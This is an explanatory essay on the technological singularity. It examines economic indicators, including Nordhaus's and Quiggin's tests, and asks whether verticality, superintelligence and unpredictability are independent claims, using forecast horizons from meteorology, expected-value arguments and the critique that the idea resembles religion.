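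He also described a world in which the singularity never comes. Hardware performance would level off, and nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he said slower progress might give people time to catch up, for example by cleanly rewriting a century of "really crummy software", though he plainly doubted they would. He thought humanity might be less likely to survive the century in such a world, because war and resource shortages would remain threats.

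Most of Vinge's signs are hard to measure, but the economist William Nordhaus looked for ones that appear in official statistics. According to *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (C C, 2018), Nordhaus reasoned in 2015 that technological progress would have to keep speeding up before a singularity. Automation would replace labour more quickly, and productivity would rise. But productivity had been weak for a long time, and he saw no systematic rise in unemployment.

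In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, such as labour and ordinary machinery. If it replaces them easily, cheaper computing should lead to faster productivity growth, a larger share of income for the owners of capital, and a larger share of computers within that capital. Most of his tests came out negative. Some trends moved in the predicted direction, such as capital's growing share of income, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades off. He concluded that it was not near. His data are older than the AI models now in dispute, so they can't show whether anything has changed since.

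Quiggin's review contains a similar test. He asked what happens to total spending on computing as its price falls. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise for each 1 percent fall in price. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the price falls to about a thousandth in twenty years, with these results:

| Elasticity of demand | Total spending on computing after 20 years |
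|---|---|
| 0.5 | About one thirty-second of the original |
| 1.0 | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | About double |
| 1.5 | About 32 times the original |

If the elasticity is well above 1, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and overall growth approaches the pace of growth in computing. If it is well below 1, computing becomes almost free and stops mattering for growth. The economy grows at the familiar rate of about 3 percent a year only if the elasticity is very close to 1. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge, and in 2005 he thought the true value was slightly above 1.

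Quiggin (2026) applied the test to AI in November 2026, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. The price of AI computation was falling very fast and demand was rising, but he asks whether demand was rising fast enough. He thinks it "a bit more plausible" that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone. He adds that nobody can tell for sure, which is a much weaker verdict than "postponed".

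Robin Hanson finds the economic signs missing too. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that AI has made little difference to most jobs, and that AI companies' revenue has levelled off far below what would justify their spending. He also notes that programmers' total pay hasn't visibly risen, though he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. This last sign is ambiguous because it depends on Quiggin's elasticity. If customers want only a little more software when it gets cheaper, more productive programmers will earn less in total.

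Some people have bet on signs like these. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* describes a three-year bet by the writer Freddie deBoer that life in the United States will stay normal. "Normal" means, among other things, that unemployment is no higher than 18 percent and that employment in professional and business services has fallen by no more than 35 percent since February 2026. The terms are clear, but a severe depression could break them without AI, and they could hold even if machines far surpassed people, because governments might keep most people in work. Kurzweil's own economic sign has a later date. FAI, an American think tank, quotes his prediction that by 2040 the debts people worried about in 2005 would look tiny beside the new wealth.

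By late 2026 some of the signs had appeared and others had not:

| Sign | Late 2026 | Sense of the word it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces major results in mathematics | Present | Superintelligence, but only in one field |
| AI speeds up AI research | Probably present at Anthropic | Intelligence explosion |
| AI builds its successors without people | Absent | Intelligence explosion |
| One machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity | Absent | Superintelligence |
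| Growth accelerates across the whole economy | Absent | Verticality |
| Machines cause mass unemployment | Absent | Vinge's approach to the singularity |
| Radical ideas soon seem ordinary | Present, but hard to measure | Vinge's approach to the singularity |
| Forecasts are no better than guesses | Absent | Unpredictability |

Marcus cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some large employers are adding staff again, partly because of AI's costs and limitations. This is evidence against the idea that machines have already made people unnecessary. It is little evidence of whether an intelligence explosion is under way inside a few companies, because one could run for some time before it affected hiring or output. Axios makes the same point about daily life, which would change only after businesses had reorganised their work and employees had learned when to trust the machines.

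The earliest signs of an explosion would therefore appear inside the AI companies, where outsiders can't see them. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion* notes that the estimate rests partly on data that aren't public. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors, in documents for its planned share sale, that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. If that happens, most people will have to learn of it from the company or from the few outsiders it lets in.

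## Whether the separate claims fit together

Some signs of a singularity had appeared by late 2026 and others had not, so it matters whether the claims behind them depend on one another. Verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability can each be true or false regardless of the other two. But the very strong versions of these claims that some writers hold cannot all be true at once.

### Eight combinations

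We can show that one claim doesn't follow from another by describing a consistent world in which the second is true and the first is false. The table gives a case for each of the eight combinations of the three claims, all hypothetical except the one in the bottom row.

| Verticality | Superintelligence | Unpredictability | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Vinge's hard takeoff, with an opaque wall across the future |
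| Yes | Yes | No | An explosion among machines that keep the values their makers chose and published |
| Yes | No | Yes | Billions of copied researchers, none cleverer than a good scientist, make discoveries nobody foresaw |
| Yes | No | No | Robot factories double in number every month and make only familiar goods |
| No | Yes | Yes | Superhuman minds develop very slowly, and their world is beyond anything we can describe |
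| No | Yes | No | A superintelligence built to keep the world as it is, which does so |
| No | No | Yes | People dissolve into a soup of shared abilities while the economy grows modestly |
| No | No | No | The late twentieth century, when growth was steady and forecasters rightly expected chips to keep improving |

The soup comes from Damien Sullivan. In a message that Finney and colleagues include, he imagined a change no science-fiction writer could describe, during which an economist would record only "a modest increase in GNP". The slow development of superhuman minds comes from a concession by Hanson. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that such minds may well appear, in a world we can hardly envision, if our descendants had a billion years to work on it. (If neither vertical progress nor superintelligence arrives, unpredictability has to refer to what follows some other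 change.)

Logically independent claims can still make one another more likely. Vinge called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He and Bostrom agreed that nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, would not bring about a singularity without superintelligence, because people would be too slow to solve the design problems. The philosopher John Danaher divides the idea into three theses of his own in *the singularity overview and framework* (2012), but warns that such divisions can hide important connections.

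Suppose each claim has a 50 percent chance of being true. If the claims were independent, the chance of all three being true would be 12.5 percent. If verticality were 80 percent likely given superintelligence, and unpredictability 70 percent likely given both, that chance would be 28 percent. The chance of all three cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one. Anyone confident of a singularity in the full sense must therefore be at least as confident that nobody can know what will follow it.

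### How the strong claims collide

Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three schools of thought into "Singularity paste". The schools' core claims fit together well: technology speeds up its own development, intelligence produces technology, and better minds would therefore make the future much stranger. But the strong version of each school's claims conflicts with the strong versions of the other two.

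Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction about 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because the forecaster assumes he can predict what superhuman engineers will do with chips. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim that those engineers would make progress much faster. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the speed explosion, computers are 16 times as fast after three and three-quarter years, while a steady two-year doubling would make them less than four times as fast.

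The intelligence explosion also conflicts with the event horizon. It is a forecast that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves and become far more capable before they reach physical limits, and we couldn't know this if it were impossible to know what such minds will do.

Ray Kurzweil's dates run into this problem. He expected machines to match people by 2029 and put the singularity in 2045, so his curve continues for sixteen years after Vinge and Good would expect it to break. He could answer with Sullivan's point that engineers already use each generation of chips to design the next. The curve therefore already includes some feedback from machines, and more feedback might not change its shape. If so, the smooth curve could continue, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

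A more modest combination of the claims avoids these conflicts. Trends could hold until machines take over the research, growth could then speed up for a while, and forecasts could become less detailed without becoming worthless.

### Foreseeing the limit of foresight

Vinge expected the point beyond which nobody can foresee anything to come between 2005 and 2030. He could give a date without contradicting himself, even though the date is itself a claim about the future, because people can often work out how much they will be able to predict without being able to make the predictions themselves.

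Meteorologists do this routinely. A weather forecast starts from measurements that are slightly wrong, and the errors grow. If an error starts at size E0 and doubles every T days, its size after t days is

E(t) = E0 · 2^(t/T)

The forecast fails when the error reaches the largest size its users can tolerate, Emax. That happens at

t = T · log2(Emax/E0)

If errors double every two days and users can tolerate a thousandfold increase, or about 9.97 doublings, the forecast fails after about 20 days. Calculating this limit requires no knowledge of the weather on day 21. Measurements ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by only 6.6 days.

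Estimates of the doubling time vary. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) gives two to three days, which would put the limit at 20 to 30 days. In the AI weather models that *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares, errors double in 33 to 37 hours, so a thousandfold increase would take about two weeks. That calculation assumes exponential growth throughout, but the errors grow roughly exponentially only for the first five to eight days.

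The formula also assumes that all errors double at the same rate. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) explains that errors spread from small structures to large ones in a finite time, and that the doubling time for the largest structures is only an upper limit for the rest. This can put a limit on the horizon that better measurements can't extend. Suppose an error takes four days to spread to the largest storms from structures half their size, two days to reach those structures from ones half their size, one day for the step before that, and so on. The total delay is always less than eight days, however fine the measurements.

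How far ahead we can predict also depends on what we are predicting. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) gives a limit of one to two days for rain from storms and small weather systems, and about two weeks for large-scale pressure patterns. Climate is predictable much further ahead. In January, we can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July, but we know that July will be warmer because the seasons depend on the Earth's tilt rather than on current winds.

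Even a calculated prediction horizon can be wrong. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days, and reports some forecasts that stayed accurate for more than 30 days. These results prove only that some starting conditions allow such long forecasts, but that is enough to cast doubt on the two-week limit.

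So it is consistent to predict a limit to prediction, but the claim needs evidence. Meteorologists can defend their limit because they specify what they are forecasting, measure the starting error and how fast it grows, and define what counts as a failed forecast. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) gives a general definition of a forecast limit as the moment when the error exceeds either a chosen tolerance or the error of a reference model. Vinge did not specify a quantity to forecast, a rate of error growth or a tolerance for error.

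The closest attempt is Hamacher's model, described by Sandberg. In it, producers set their supply according to the price, and the price then responds to the supply. Depending on how buyers and sellers react, the market settles down, repeats a cycle or becomes chaotic. In a chaotic market, the rate at which small uncertainties grow determines the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the market can be predicted. Hamacher found such horizons more likely when the model represented one product replacing another. This is a proper calculation, but it covers the market for a single product, which is much narrower than the whole human future.

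Someone who wanted to justify the unpredictability claim could start by measuring how errors in old AI forecasts grew over time. Suppose the errors doubled every year, and a forecast was useless once its error had grown eightfold. Forecasts would then be useful up to three years ahead. If superhuman minds made errors double every six months, forecasts would be useful only eighteen months ahead, but the latest date they could reach would still move forward as time passed. For no forecast to reach past a fixed date, the doubling time would have to shrink towards zero as that date approached, and it would have to do so for every question.

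The comparison with weather fails in one respect, because the equations of the atmosphere are the same on day 21 as on day 1, whereas Vinge thought that superhuman minds would make our models obsolete. Errors growing within a model can't show that the model will stop applying. That needs a separate argument about superhuman minds, which would also have to rule out anything, such as a known goal, that would still allow some prediction, as the seasons do for weather.

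### Whether anyone would have a reason to steer

Bostrom's objection to total unpredictability was that it would leave people no reason to try to make the singularity go well. The standard formula for the expected value of an action a makes his point precise:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) · V(o)

The sum runs over every possible outcome o. P(o | a) is the chance of that outcome if people take action a, and V(o) is how good the outcome would be. If nobody can know anything about how present actions affect the world after the singularity, P(o | a) is the same for every action. Years of safety research then have the same expected value as no preparation, at least for outcomes after the singularity.

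The argument shows that nobody can consistently call the future wholly unknowable and also tell people how to prepare for it. Vinge came close to this inconsistency when he defended the strong claim but said that speculation could be a matter of life and death. The argument doesn't show that the future is predictable, because our efforts might be pointless.

It also leaves open whether to have a singularity at all. Someone who knew nothing about the world after a singularity might prefer to delay it, since the present world is at least familiar. But choosing to delay means putting some value on the unknown world, and a cautious person would choose differently from a gambler.

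The argument also does not count against weaker claims of unpredictability. If preparation raised the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent, people would have a very strong reason to prepare, even though forecasters would still be wrong about half the time.

David Wood, in Transpolitica's chapter on the singularity, writes that its outcomes are "practically impossible to foresee" but that people have no time to lose. He imagines a terrorist who has wired a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will explode, but everyone knows the result will be devastating. The example shows that something uncertain can still be urgent, but only the date is uncertain, whereas the unpredictability claim is about the result. Wood's other argument is better. He expects superintelligent beings to have ideas we can't conceive, and therefore expects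 profound changes without knowing which ones. But that is a forecast about the world after the singularity, so he has given up the strong claim as well.

### Hanson's complaint

Hanson doubted that much was left to discuss once the strong claim was gone. He explained in a message headed *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that he had asked specifically about Vinge's version to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". When Vinge reduced his idea to two short points, Hanson gave up on a focused discussion, because Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but he kept them out of his concept and, Hanson said, was unwilling to defend them.

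Hanson was only partly right. Because the claims are independent, Vinge did well to keep speed out of the definition. Including it would have made it hard to tell which claim a piece of evidence supported. Vinge also took a firmer position than Hanson acknowledged. That September he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, followed by no singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage complexity. But he offered no model that produced this ranking, so critics had little to test.

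Yudkowsky objected to treating the singularity as just an idea in Vinge's mind, saying that Vinge had noticed it, not invented it. But another message in the same exchange quotes Yudkowsky as agreeing that Vinge's version was too abstract to debate until somebody added a specific model with assumptions others could challenge. The later condition that returns to research, r, must exceed 1 comes from a model of that kind. It can be used to test whether an explosion is possible, but not whether anyone could foresee the results.

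Yudkowsky also parodied the discussion in the style of the King James Bible. In the parody, each participant saw the singularity in terms of his own trade, and the whole truth "was known to none". The mathematician saw models breaking down, and the economist saw a revolution at "a rapid but knowable pace".

### The charge of disguised religion

The parody touched on a serious charge, that belief in the singularity resembles religious hope. David Brin, a novelist who took part in the 1998 discussion, placed the singularity in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. People had looked first to prayer and moral discipline, and later to science. Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies had attracted bright people who expected something close to salvation and often despised ordinary society. Max More thought the idea combined excitement about technology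 with Christian hopes of an apocalypse and a perfect age to follow.

Anders Sandberg worried about how the idea affected people's thinking. He said many discussions ended when somebody declared that nobody can predict anything after the singularity, just as a believer might end one by appealing to the will of God.

The resemblance critics saw between the singularity and religion was real. In his own 1998 contribution, Yudkowsky called the last stage of the singularity the "Techno-Rapture" and put his allegiance to the singularity above his allegiance to humanity. By 2007 he was complaining about people who dismissed the whole subject as "geek religion" without having encountered any of the arguments.

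None of these critics treated the resemblance to religion as proof that a singularity would not happen. One of them, More, doubted that it would, but for practical reasons such as the slow pace of institutions, and he gave the idea's appeal only as a reason to examine it carefully. Brin thought some kind of singularity highly likely, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and the alternative to a rapid growth in wisdom was too awful to accept. Given his own history of failed hopes, he should have distrusted that argument, because an outcome can be awful and still happen.

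An idea's appeal affects how much we should trust the people who believe it. Suppose 60 percent of experts would expect a singularity if one were coming, and 20 percent if none were. An expert's belief then favours a singularity by three to one. If the idea is so attractive that 50 percent would expect one even if none were coming, the same belief favours it by only 1.2 to one. Embarrassment can have the opposite effect, leading people to reject an idea because it sounds like religion. Neither bias changes whether the claims are true, and the best way to avoid both is to use evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the idea, such as a careful measurement of r.

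Vinge suspected he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". When he read Yudkowsky's case that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, he wanted to agree. He then noticed that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true. But he added that both claims are sometimes true, and that people would have to compare their scenarios with events.

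In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) suggests a more ordinary source of bias. Forecasters of radical change like to put it about twenty years away, which is near enough to hold attention but far enough for the necessary breakthroughs to seem possible. Twenty years may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong.

### Other names

Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" partly because it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura and people used it in so many senses. He calls the process an "intelligence explosion" and the result "superintelligence". Sandberg reports that some critics want to avoid the word, but he prefers to sort out its meanings.

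Other writers have proposed replacements for "singularity", most of which emphasise one of the claims. Damien Broderick's "the Spike" describes the shape of a curve, so it suits verticality, and Alexander Chislenko's "concept horizon" suits unpredictability. Peter McCluskey suggested "the transcendence" because "singularity" encourages apocalyptic expectations. Vinge admitted that the greatest weakness of his term was probably that it suggests something becomes infinite. He liked McCluskey's alternative but noted that it had religious associations too.

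Researchers now mostly use narrower terms. Forethought writes about a "software intelligence explosion", and others use "takeoff" for the speed of the transition. Thorstad keeps "singularity hypothesis" but ties it to the growth of machine intelligence. Executives such as Altman and Musk still announce "the singularity".

A new name does not guarantee a clear meaning. "Recursive self-improvement" already has at least three, as METR's researchers found.
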